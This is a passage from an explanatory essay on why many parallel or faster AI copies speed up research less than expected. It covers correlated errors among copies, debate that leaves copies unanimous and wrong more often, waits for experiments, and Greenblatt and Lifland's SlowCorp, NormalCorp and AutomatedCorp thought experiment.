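A thousand people asked to estimate something make many different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and the same training, so they often make the same mistake. For an average of n estimates whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the effective number of independent estimates is:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

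With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones, and a million are still worth no more than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of copies is worth at most two independent ones.

Discussion can make this worse. In another experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the same small model debate exam questions for three rounds. After the debate, they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered without talking. Treating agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have misled a developer about seven times as often after a debate.

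When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two different models, their errors became less correlated, but the accuracy of a vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. An outside check helps more, because it can reject a mistake that every copy makes. If one copy in 10,000 finds a valid proof, a proof checker will accept it even if the other 9,999 agree on something false. There is no such check for judging a business strategy or a political risk, so extra copies add much less.

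Copies also duplicate each other's work because they share habits of thought. One commenter in an online discussion of automated research suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Giving groups different starting points, as OpenAI did, reduces the overlap but doesn't supply ideas that none of the copies would have.

### Waiting for experiments

Some steps depend on the outside world, and running more copies or faster ones doesn't speed them up. Cells in a laboratory take time to grow, for example. A month-long training run still takes a month if the researcher waiting for it thinks 50 times as fast as a person, though it would feel like about four years to that researcher.

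Amdahl's formula also applies to faster researchers, with their speed in place of the number of copies. If a human team spends 5% of a project waiting for results, researchers who work 50 times as fast finish it 14.5 times as fast. If the team spends 20% waiting, they finish it only 4.6 times as fast. The faster researchers can plan better experiments while they wait, or run smaller ones. But AI experiments need the same chips as the copies do, so running more researchers leaves less compute for testing their ideas.

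Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate how much extra working time would be worth under such limits. They imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100-years:

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | 10 million |
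| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year gives them 50 years of working time. SlowCorp has 50 times as many chips as NormalCorp but only a week to use them. Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to achieve no more than NormalCorp does in about five weeks. If so, they argue, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a gain similar to going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, at least tenfold and probably about twentyfold. On this view, sequential thinking time is worth more than extra hardware, since a researcher with only a week can't learn from one experiment before designing the next.

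SlowCorp has a smaller and less talented staff as well as less time, so not all of its disadvantage comes from lack of time. Current research methods suit the current ratio of people to chips, and a company that had always had 625,000 chips per researcher would have developed other methods, such as automated searches over thousands of designs. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AI researchers are diverse enough to find the best ideas, and they base their numbers on judgment rather than measurement.

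One of those judgments affects the choice between more copies and faster ones. Because research is hard to divide among workers, Greenblatt and Lifland raise the number of workers to a power below one. They use roughly 0.7 for the step from 800 workers to 4,000, and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. With an exponent of 0.3, 50 times as many researchers get only about 3.2 times as much done, whereas making each researcher 50 times as fast would get 50 times as much done, apart from the time spent waiting.

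Faster copies each need more hardware, however. By Steinhardt's rule, a cluster that runs its copies four times as fast can run only an eighth as many. With an exponent of 0.7, the smaller, faster group achieves about 7% less. With an exponent of 0.3, it achieves a little more than twice as much. The two groups achieve the same amount at an exponent of two thirds, so faster copies are better for research with a lower exponent, which is harder to divide, and more copies are better for research with a higher one.
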